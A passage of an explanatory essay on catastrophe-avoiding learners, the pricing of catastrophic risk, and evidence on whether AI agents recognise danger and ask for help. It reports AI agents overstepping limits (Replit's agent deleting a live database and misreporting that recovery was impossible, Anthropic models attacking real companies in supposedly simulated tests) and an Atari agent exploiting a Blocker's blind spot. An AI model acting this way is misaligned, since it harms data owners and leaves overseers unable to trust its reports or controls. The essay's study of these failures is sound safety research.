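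With ten rules, a million rounds, situations between 0 and 1, two actions and L = 1, the paper's settings are p = 0.1 and a distance of 0.0001. The learner makes at most about 460 errors, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001, for a total of 0.046. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the learner survives the run with a probability of at least 95%. Both parts of the method are needed, because Hedge alone would allow 460 errors of any size, and the familiarity test alone would allow close to a million errors of 0.0001 each, for a total risk of almost 100.

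In this example, the learner makes about 100,000 queries at random. The familiarity test adds at most about 20,000, because situations that trigger it and have the same answer must lie more than 0.0001 apart, and only 10,000 such points fit between 0 and 1 for each action. So the learner asks in at most about 12% of rounds. With a billion rounds, the settings change to p = 0.03 and a distance of one millionth. The learner then asks in about 3% of rounds, and its total risk is at most 0.0046. A longer run allows more queries, so the learner can use a stricter familiarity test.

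### Cut-offs against a hostile opponent

Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm for a case that ordinary online learning cannot handle, in which an adversary picks the readings and the mentor calls every reading above some cut-off dangerous.

Here the learner divides the line into short intervals. It asks the mentor the first time a reading falls in an interval, and copies that answer for later readings in the same interval. Once it has used an interval a set number of times, it splits it in half and treats each half as a new interval. With a million rounds, readings between 0 and 1, and L = 1, it can start with intervals about 1/32,000 wide and split each after about 32 uses. The bounds are then about 158,000 queries and a total risk of 0.004.

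The adversary can still cause errors, but only in the interval that contains the cut-off. Every reading there is so close to the cut-off that, by local generalization, an error is almost harmless. An ordinary learner loses a full point for each wrong answer, even when the reading is close to the cut-off. Nobody knows yet whether something similar is possible against a fully hostile adversary for every class with finite VC dimension.

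### Three reductions

Plaut and colleagues ended their first paper by asking whether a learner with a mentor could also earn high rewards in an MDP with traps and no resets, while querying the mentor less and less often. Their second paper proves that it can, using three reductions, each of which turns any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one. A better algorithm for the first problem would therefore improve the final result without a new proof. The same ten-rule example shows what each reduction adds.

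In the easiest problem, the learner sees the mentor's action after every round and only has to predict it. If the mentor follows one of ten candidate rules, a standard algorithm makes at most 1.58 × ln 10, or about 3.6, errors in expectation, no matter how many rounds there are.

The first reduction removes most of this feedback. The learner asks the mentor in about 32,000 of the million rounds, chosen at random, and the standard algorithm learns from those rounds alone. Because they are a random sample, errors are about as common in the remaining rounds as in these. The number of errors therefore rises by a factor of 1,000,000/32,000, from 3.6 to about 115. This step assumes the mentor's rule is on the learner's list. Otherwise, the standard bounds on errors grow like the square root of the number of rounds, which is too fast for the last step.

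The second reduction adds the familiarity test, now with a distance of 0.001. Each error adds a risk of at most 0.001, so the total risk is at most 0.115. The test adds at most about 2,100 queries, for a total of about 34,000. Compared with the first paper's settings, the learner asks less than a third as often, but the bound on its risk is two and a half times as high.

The third reduction goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an MDP, and it leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues split the difference between the mentor's and the learner's total rewards, each on its own path, into two parts:

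state-based regret = the mentor's reward on its own path − the reward for taking the mentor's actions on the learner's path

action-based regret = the reward for taking the mentor's actions on the learner's path − the learner's reward

Once a learner is in Hell, all of its loss is state-based, meaning that it comes from being in a bad state rather than from choosing bad actions there. Measures such as γ-regret leave out this kind of loss, so a learner in Hell can pass them.

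Action-based regret is easy to bound because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each error loses at most 1, for a total of at most about 115. The bound on state-based regret relies on the assumption that local generalization also holds for the effects of actions. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next states differ from those under the mentor's own choice by at most L times the distance between the two states.

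They then set the payoff in each round of the second reduction to the probability that the next state belongs to a chosen set, which can be any set of states, such as everything outside Hell. The second reduction limits the learner's total shortfall on these payoffs to 0.115, so at any point in the run the learner's chance of being in the set is at most 0.115 lower than the mentor's. The learner never sees payoffs, so it behaves the same way whichever set they choose. The limit therefore holds for all sets at once, without anyone having to tell the learner which states are traps.

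So the learner's expected loss from being in worse states is at most 0.115 per round, or about 115,000 over the run. Adding the two parts gives a regret of at most about 11.5% of the largest possible reward. Over a trillion rounds, the same calculation gives a bound of about 0.4%, and the learner queries the mentor in 0.1% of rounds.

### How this gets round Heaven or Hell

In Heaven or Hell, this learner starts with an empty record, so no action counts as familiar and it lets the mentor make the first choice instead of guessing.

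In a longer run the learner eventually acts alone, and one error could still lead it into a trap, where it could lose up to T rounds of reward. The second reduction therefore has to make the total risk go to zero as T grows.

Regret is measured against the mentor, who may be far from optimal. In the stay-or-leave example, if the mentor never leaves, the learner never leaves either, and its regret is zero even if leaving would have led to Heaven. If the mentor goes to Hell, the learner follows, also with zero regret. Kosoy's learner competes with the optimal policy, but it needs a list of possible environments and a finite set of states. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, which suits a world where the learner never sees exactly the same situation twice. As far as they know, theirs is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for such MDPs when they may contain traps.

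They accept the dependence on the mentor and argue that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such person exists for some application, they suggest that perhaps nobody should build it.

### Asking in many dimensions

For situations described by n numbers, regret and queries both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1 the exponent is 3/4, which gives about 32,000 queries in a million rounds. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, because the learner has to gather answers from all over the space of situations, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with n. The table ignores constants and assumes that each of the n numbers lies between 0 and 1.

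| Numbers per situation (n) | Queries in a million rounds | Distance that counts as familiar | Rounds until queries fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.001 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 316,000 | 0.1 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.28 | 10^44 |

When ten numbers describe each situation, the learner asks the mentor in more than half of all rounds, and the regret bound is equally large and therefore nearly useless. The familiarity test is also very loose. A distance of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the range of any one number, and if L = 1, an error at that distance may raise the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points.

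This seems to come from the size of the space, and probably not from traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which the learner can recover from every error. Starting the learner with a large set of the mentor's past decisions might help, because it wouldn't have to cover the whole space with its own queries.

Until then, a practical learner has to guess more readily than the theorem allows. Text embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent the meaning of a text, usually have hundreds of entries. With 500 entries, the formula gives queries in about 99% of a million rounds. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) uses text embeddings on real question-answering data, and one of its classifiers has a setting for how aggressively it guesses.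 Guessing more readily is a sensible compromise when an error is just a wrong answer, but the familiarity test is meant for worse errors.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Plaut and colleagues say plainly that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and they list several reasons.

The most serious limitation is that the learner must compute distances between situations exactly. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. A good but imperfect detector would break the argument at its most important point. If it mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, the learner may take an action that the mentor has never taken in any nearby situation, and the limit on how much harm an error can do no longer applies.

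The learner also has to know a class of rules that contains the mentor's. If the best rule in its class disagrees with the mentor in 1% of rounds, the learner can expect about 10,000 errors in a million rounds. Even if each error carries a risk of 0.001, the bound on total risk is 10, which guarantees nothing. The learner also has to see the whole state. If two patients look identical to the learner but one has an allergy that is missing from the file, the distance between them is zero, and the learner will treat them alike without asking the mentor.

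Computation is also an obstacle. When the class of rules is infinite, the algorithm keeps a weight for every rule on a finite list that approximates the class. Over a million rounds, the bound on the list's length is 41 million rules for a VC dimension of 1 and about 10^76 for a VC dimension of 10. Other researchers have found ways to avoid writing out such lists, but Plaut and colleagues leave applying them here to future work.

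The bound on total risk is proportional to the constant L, though the learner doesn't need to know L. In the ten-rule example with L = 1, the bound is 0.115 after a million rounds and falls to 0.01 after about 18 billion. If the risk can instead climb from 0 to 1 within a thousandth of the range, as it might near the edge of a cliff, L is 1,000 and the bound takes about 10^22 rounds to reach 0.01. A learner that doesn't know L can't tell which of these cases it is in.

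### Learning without a mentor

Some systems will have no mentor to ask, at least not immediately. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option to do nothing. The learner starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations and behaves unpredictably elsewhere, and in each round it either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit, and this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. A situation's unfamiliarity is its distance from a central, fully familiar situation where the policy is known to earn a positive reward.

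They first show that a learner has to check this distance before it acts. Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. But if very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, following the policy in the first round regardless of the situation can make the learner's expected regret infinite.

Caution can't guarantee low regret when every situation is too unfamiliar. Suppose L = 1 and every situation in a million-round run is a million units away from the familiar one. In one world the policy earns 1 each round, and in another it loses 999,999 each time. A learner that never follows the policy gives up a million in the first world, and a learner that follows it even once loses at least 999,999 in the second. Either way, regret averaged over the two worlds is at least about 500,000. This example has no trap states, but a single loss about as large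 as the total reward available in the run has the same effect.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation. Inside the region, no loss can exceed L times its radius, so the learner follows the policy there unless it already has evidence that the policy does harm. Outside the region, it always abstains. The region is larger for longer runs, so if the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, a shrinking share of them falls outside, and regret is sublinear. The bound again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

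This learner finds out where the policy is harmful by suffering limited harm. Plaut and colleagues had suggested something similar as future work, giving the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. The guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor, because only average regret goes to zero, not total regret. The method suits a factory robot that may break some parts while it learns, as long as the designer has set the trusted region so that nothing worse can happen inside it.

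## Whether catastrophes have a price and present AI errors can be undone

A factory that lets a robot break a few parts while it learns has put a price on a broken part. Decision theorists disagree about whether a death, or something worse, also has a finite price. The answer determines which guarantees a designer can use.

### The argument for a finite price

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, implies that every catastrophe is only finitely bad. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if they gave each outcome a number and maximised the probability-weighted average. The continuity axiom is the one that rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Let B be the present situation, A a slight improvement and C a catastrophe. Stefánsson explains in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*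 that the axiom requires some probability p, above 0 and below 1, at which a rational person is indifferent between keeping B and taking a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If p is 0.999999, the catastrophe is 999,999 times as bad as the improvement is good.

People seem to trade small risks of death for small gains every day. Stefánsson's example is someone who crosses back over the street for a dropped £5 note. If that adds a 1 in 100 million chance of death, the person treats death as no worse than losing £5 a hundred million times. Stefánsson replies that such behaviour doesn't make it irrational to refuse other risks, and that the danger may not occur to the person. A social planner might refuse any risk of human extinction if the only gain were one extra minute of happy life for one person.

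A better argument that catastrophes have a price is that ordinary trades lead step by step to catastrophic ones. Suppose someone earns £100,000 a year, cares only about income and values every pound equally. A 50% chance of losing £1 is then a fair exchange for a 50% chance of gaining £1. So is a 33% chance of losing £2 if the person gains £1 otherwise, or a 25% chance of losing £3. Each step makes the loss £1 larger and less likely, and the chain ends with a 1 in 100,001 chance of losing the whole income, again with a £1 gain otherwise. Stefánsson proves a general version that assumes only that people accept small trades between neighbouring outcomes, that a higher chance of the good outcome can always make up for a slightly worse bad one, and that indifference carries over from step to step. It holds even if some pounds are worth more to the person than others.

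Anyone who wants an absolute limit therefore has to refuse one of the steps. Stefánsson shows that refusing is consistent if the person draws a line, possibly a fuzzy one, below which outcomes count as catastrophic, and stops trading there. Awkwardly, two nearly identical incomes on either side of the line get very different treatment. Stefánsson finds it too extreme to reject every gamble with some risk of catastrophe, however large the possible gain.

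### What an infinite price forbids

Giving a catastrophe an infinite loss fails as a model of an absolute limit, as Smith shows in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose a doctor has three medicines for an otherwise fatal disease, and they cause a fatal reaction in 1 in 5, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million patients. Infinity times any positive probability is still infinity, so all three have the same expected loss and the doctor may give any of them. The same rule forbids a short drive to buy a friend headache pills if one such drive in 10 million kills somebody.

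Lexicographic utility solves the doctor's problem. It gives each outcome two numbers, here one for deaths and one for headaches, and compares headaches only when deaths are tied, as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. The doctor then has to pick the safest medicine. But the rule still forbids the drive, because even a tiny chance of death outweighs any number of headaches. Smith therefore adds a threshold, such as 1 in 5 million, below which the driver may ignore a risk.

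| Rule | Three medicines | Drive to the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite price | Picks the safest | Allows it if a death is less bad than 10 million headaches |
| Infinite price | Allows all three | Forbids it |
| Lexicographic utility | Picks the safest | Forbids it |
| Lexicographic utility with a threshold | Picks the safest | Allows it |

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects to risk thresholds because two actions may each fall below the threshold but together exceed it, so that each is permissible but doing both is not. Suppose a court may convict when the chance of innocence is just under 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 such convictions, it has almost certainly punished an innocent person, and probably about ten. Huemer's other options for an absolutist are no better, since a ban on every risk would rule out nearly every action, and a ban only on actions that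 are certain to cause harm would rule out almost none.

Smith gives a similar example, in which one pill in a pile of 10 million is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The risk from each pill is below the threshold, so the rule seems to allow giving one to a friend. Applied to one pill at a time, it would also allow giving out the whole pile, which is certain to kill someone. Smith proposes ignoring abnormal risks rather than improbable ones, but a learner would then need a way to measure abnormality.

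Small risks add up over a run. Limiting a run's total risk avoids Huemer's paradox within that run, but someone still has to decide which risks to include in the total. If a company operates 1,000 copies of a system and each has a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, the company should expect about ten catastrophes.

### Methods for each view

Any method that adds catastrophes to ordinary losses must assign each catastrophe a finite loss, because the method's regret bound grows with the largest loss. Taylor's scheme also starts by assigning catastrophes a finite loss, and Christiano's low-stakes argument needs a finite limit on how much loss one decision can cause.

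Someone who insists on an absolute limit can still use a failure budget of zero, or a predictor that answers only when all the remaining rules agree. But zero tolerance, taken literally, excludes most of the guarantees in this field, including Kosoy's, because they allow a small probability of failure.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend lexicographic utility to MDPs. They drop continuity for a single unsafe outcome and assume that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The agent then has to compare the probability of staying safe first and the expected reward second. They prove that some fixed policy without random choices is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs, which cap an expected safety cost, don't always have such a policy. (The proof discounts both parts of the score, so a catastrophe far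 in the future counts for less than an early one.)

They also compare the methods on a task where the agent can take a shortcut through an unsafe area. With a penalty or a limit above zero, the agent may take the shortcut, while with a limit of zero or a lexicographic score it goes around. If every path has some risk, no path meets a limit of zero, but the lexicographic score still picks the safest one.

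*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that provably converge to such policies, but convergence doesn't limit catastrophes during learning. A learner also has only estimates of the risks, and two estimates almost never tie exactly, so a reward that only breaks ties would hardly ever matter. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that allows some slack in each objective, which brings back a threshold.

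The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues is useful under either view because the learner's extra risk compared with its mentor goes to zero as the run gets longer. In the ten-rule example, that risk is at most 0.0046 over a billion rounds. If a catastrophe counts as a million ordinary errors, this adds an expected loss of at most 4,600 ordinary errors, or 0.0000046 a round. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to choose this weight in advance. A strict absolutist would still object that the learner could have asked the mentor every time.

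No experiment can prove that a preference is irrational, but measurements could make the dispute irrelevant for a particular system. Suppose any two of its possible policies either have equal risk or differ in risk by at least one in a million, and their rewards differ by at most 1,000 units. Any price above a billion units then leads to the same choice as an absolute limit. Showing this requires a reliable estimate of the smallest nonzero difference in risk between the available policies, which nobody has for a complex AI system.

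### Shah and Kosoy on traps

All of this matters most for harm that nobody can undo. In the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, summarised Kosoy's paper on the learner that delegates to a mentor. Shah called traps a good way to formalise the problem, but thought it "extremely unlikely" that an AI system would take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident, and worried much more about one that does so on purpose.

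Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes are also cases of ignorance, from an appropriate perspective. For example, a system that tampers with its own reward signal looks hostile, but the learner lacks information about which states make the signal stop matching what its designers want. Kosoy would treat those states as traps with zero reward, and the learner would avoid them because the mentor does. In a second example, one of the learner's hypotheses behaves like a schemer, predicting correctly until a critical moment and then making false predictions that would lead the learner into disaster. At that moment the hypotheses disagree, so the learner delegates to the mentor, whose choice counts against the false hypothesis.

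Shah accepted this at a high level but objected that the learner needs the right hypotheses. Suppose a system that maximises paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the mentor doesn't realise that it is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. As in the nuclear reactor example, Kosoy relied on the mentor's diary, in which the learner would have to explain its plans. But Kosoy conceded that the diary is not enough protection against manipulation, because the system could write down every argument for a plan and none against it. Shah also asked whether the method is just a more efficient way for a person to review every action, and Kosoy agreed that this more or less describes the current version.

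Kosoy's reply is convincing for the learner in the theorem. That learner pursues the reward it has, so its harmful actions come from false beliefs or from a reward that leaves something out. Shah also worries about systems that training has given other aims, and the theorem doesn't describe those. Even so, in an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely.

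Investigators could distinguish the two explanations in a real case by taking the record of a harmful action, correcting the system's information and rerunning the system from that point. If the system no longer takes the action, ignorance was at least part of the cause and a mentor could have helped. If it still does, asking for help is the wrong remedy.

### Damage by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

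In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When its owner, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, asked about recovery, the agent said that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's guide describes a rollback that covers database changes.

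The agent said the deletion was permanent when it was reversible, and the data could have been lost for good if Lemkin had believed it. A learner that has to avoid irreversible actions needs to know which ones they are, and this agent was wrong about a feature of its own product. Mistaking a permanent deletion for a reversible one would be more dangerous, because the agent would have less reason to be careful. After the incident, Replit began to separate test databases from live ones and to work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

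Public records can also be wrong about reversibility. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-written entry in an incident database, lists Lemkin's case as permanent data loss. A few days after that case, the software writer Vanlightly came across another, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. Whether such a deletion is permanent depends on whether the user kept a copy.

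More serious cases came from tests that people had assumed were harmless. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers seven test runs in four incidents. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. In one incident, a model copied a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. The owner can restore deleted records if there is a backup, but nobody can be sure that every copy of the private data has been deleted.

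Several safety methods rely on harmless tests, including Christiano's rehearsals, Taylor's scheme and roll-outs in a simulator. In Taylor's scheme, a million-round run includes about 100,000 tests or more, and the total risk from real use is below 10^−13. If one test in 10,000 were accidentally connected to the real world, about ten tests would be live. A single live test of a choice with a 1% risk of catastrophe would exceed the planned total risk by a factor of at least 100 billion. The bound is therefore reliable only if someone has verified that the tests are isolated.

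Anthropic's first report, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. In September Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards believing the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence against it. Part of the evidence for this came from reruns of the kind that could separate Shah's explanation from Kosoy's, and the results differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the investigators made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

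So ignorance explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well, but Mythos 5's only in part. Neither case fits Shah's picture of a system working against people, because Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The harm was also far from catastrophic, so these cases don't refute Shah's view that accidental catastrophes are extremely unlikely.

The incidents prove that people sometimes mistake a live setting for a harmless one, but not how often. Anthropic first found three incidents in 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet, or 1 in 47,000. That search missed some connected runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four, or 1 in 120 million. Neither figure is the chance that a model does damage when a test is accidentally live, because neither search counted only such tests. Anthropic warned in July, in a passage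 Constellation Research quoted, that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one exercise, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. These rates are for an artificial situation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

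Calculating a real rate would require counting all the tests that were accidentally live, including those in which nothing went wrong. To find out how often the damage lasts, investigators would also have to ask the owners what they recovered, since neither an agent's own account nor a public database is reliable on this. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened, and could start the count.

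## Whether a learner can recognise danger and get help in time

In a dangerous case, abstaining and asking for help protect a learner only if it notices that it shouldn't act alone and a competent mentor answers before the harm is done. The guarantees for cautious predictors and mentored learners assume both. Experiments can measure how often each happens, and so far the rates are low.

### Noticing an unfamiliar input

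An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the data a system learned from, such as a photo of an animal that was not in an image classifier's training data. A detector gives every input a familiarity score and flags those below a threshold. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared eight methods on a standard benchmark. They set the threshold so that a detector correctly identified 95% of one kind of image, familiar or unfamiliar, and then measured its error rate on the other kind. On five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the best method for each network still got 34% to 55% of the other kind wrong.

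Some researchers set the detector to classify 95% of familiar images correctly, and others set it to classify 95% of unfamiliar images correctly. If the 95% refers to familiar images, a learner with this detector would act alone on a third to a half of the unfamiliar ones. If it refers to unfamiliar images, the learner would miss only 5% of them, but it would also ask its mentor for help with a third to a half of the familiar ones.

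A good result on one network may not carry over to another. The method with the 34% error rate had a 90% error rate when Guglielmo and Masana applied it to a network of a different design. Another method did far worse than chance on one network, so it tended to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. Their own method varied less, with error rates of 41% to 55% across the five networks.

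Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring rules won't fix this. A classifier learns only what separates its training classes, so one trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog a truck. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far each image's internal features lay from those of the training data scored 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

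They also restricted a detector to the most informative features, which raised its score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But picking those features requires knowing what the unfamiliar images look like, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others.

This is a problem for the learner of Plaut and colleagues. The bound of 0.115 on its total risk in the ten-rule example allows for about 115 errors and assumes a perfect familiarity test. Suppose all 115 errors fall in unfamiliar situations, the test misses 5% of them, and acting alone in such a situation has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The missed cases then add 0.575 to the total risk, five times the original bound.

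### Guessing instead of declining

Language models can decline to answer, and the best current evidence on whether they do comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined. In October 2026 the firm reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

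Rates can fall quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% to 51% between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. (The firm removed some questions in October, so the later 59% doesn't prove that OpenAI's models have become worse again.)

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but it did not guess least. Its net score, roughly right answers minus wrong ones, was 46, which implies wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, or two thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong, so someone who has to act on the answers might well prefer it. But a low rate of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right isn't a sign of competence. In an earlier version of the rankings by Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, and a model that declined every question would score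 0%.

None of this measures catastrophic action, because the test consists of factual questions. A wrong answer damages nothing, and the model can always decline safely and without penalty. An agent about to run a command on a live server isn't given a question it can decline. It has to notice by itself that the command is irreversible, or that it is mistaken about where it is, as Anthropic's models were when they attacked real companies during supposed simulations. A model that declines every obscure factual question could still run that command.

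Even if the rates did carry over, they would be too high. A model that guesses wrongly on 4% of the cases beyond its knowledge has a 1.7% chance of getting through 100 such cases without an error.

### Choosing when to ask

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) directly tested the decision to ask for help. In their benchmark, a "novice" program masters a set of tasks and then faces altered versions of them. At any step it can hand control to an expert program, and it can take control back later. It cannot practise with the expert beforehand. Its score is the reward it earns minus a penalty for each step the expert takes, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

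One study compared 23 methods for deciding when a novice should ask an expert for help, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. Some methods asked when the novice's confidence was low, and others when an out-of-distribution detector judged the situation unfamiliar. The baselines were fixed rules, such as always using the expert, or asking at random with a tuned probability. No method was best in more than 3 environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The confidence rules significantly outperformed the detector in 10 environments. A policy that had trained with the expert on the altered tasks did substantially better in 10 environments, so better timing of requests could still improve results considerably.

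Asking for help at random scores well here because the score is an average, and an expert who takes over at arbitrary moments raises it. But random asking gives little protection at dangerous steps, since a learner that asks at random in 30% of rounds faces, on average, 70% of those steps without help.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave coding agents 300 tasks, having removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each. The agent could question a simulated human, which supplied a missing piece only when asked about it. The table shows how often each agent failed to ask about a missing piece and how many tasks it solved.

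| Model | Database tasks: gaps missed | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Software tasks: gaps missed | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 86% | 5% | 77% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 86% | 17% | 73% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 89% | 35% | 64% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 91% | 39% | 65% | 69% | 9% |

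The agents were capable of the work, but they filled gaps in their information with confident assumptions instead of asking. When they did ask, many of their questions were useless. On the software tasks, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions concerned a real gap, so a human mentor would have received nearly three useless questions for each useful one.

The simulated human was stricter than a colleague, who might guess what a vague question meant. These models are also several releases old. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions and solve more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. But these are the closest figures available to a rate of missed warnings, and the best agent missed more than a third.

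An agent may also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at fixed points during the work, over more than 6,000 runs. In their model, if C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information, an answer now is worth at most 1 − C times what it would have been worth at the start, because the agent cannot undo those actions.

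On the benchmark with the clearest results, agents with full instructions succeeded at least once in three attempts 80% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that didn't know the goal. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through the task succeeded 78% of the time, but those that learned it at 30% succeeded only 50% of the time, and by 70% learning it no longer helped. Learning which data to use helped somewhat until about halfway through, but agents that learned this at 90% did worse than agents that never did (25% against 33%). On a second benchmark, where even fully informed agents mostly failed, the timing of goal information had no reliable effect.

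Left to themselves, the agents asked questions late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. Late answers wasted some computing time in these tasks, but in an environment with traps they would come after the learner had entered one.

### What the mentor's attention costs

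In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train a game-playing agent without any catastrophes. For about four hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game and blocked each catastrophic move before it took effect. A neural network trained to imitate the human's decisions then took over permanently as the "Blocker".

The catastrophes were outcomes the researchers chose to forbid. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented all of these, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. It worked less well in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. There it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

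An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed in a more worrying way, because the agent learned to get around it. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment, since it then repeated an easy part of the game. After 16 million frames, it found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger, and it learned to die there. It found this blind spot by searching for reward, although nobody had designed it to deceive the Blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

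Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour with a product:

hours of watching = time per frame × frames per catastrophic attempt × number of such attempts the Blocker needs to see

In Pong, a person needed about 0.8 seconds to check each frame, and the agent at first tried to enter the forbidden zone about once every 166 frames, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. This kind of oversight is slowest when the agent is already fairly safe, because its dangerous attempts are rare. The Pong agent soon learned to avoid the zone and then tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching. For a harder game, where an agent might need 100 million frames to encounter all the dangers, the estimate was at least a year.

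A mentor who only answers questions does less work than one who watches everything. In Plaut and colleagues' work, the learner asks roughly 34,000 questions in a million rounds when a single number describes each situation. Answering them at 0.8 seconds each would take under eight hours, but a doctor who needs a minute for each X-ray would take 71 working days. Checking all 400 million of the Cursor feature's daily requests at 0.8 seconds each would take about 11,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

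The game also made the mentor's job easy, because the human could avert every catastrophe at the last moment. By contrast, losing a point in Pong often results from a decisive error hundreds of frames earlier, and a mentor would need real skill at the game to catch it.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most later work on robots still relies on a human operator to watch, decide when to step in and correct the robot. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to do these jobs and keeps the human as a backup. This saves labour, but the second agent must itself recognise danger.

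### People who supervise fast agents

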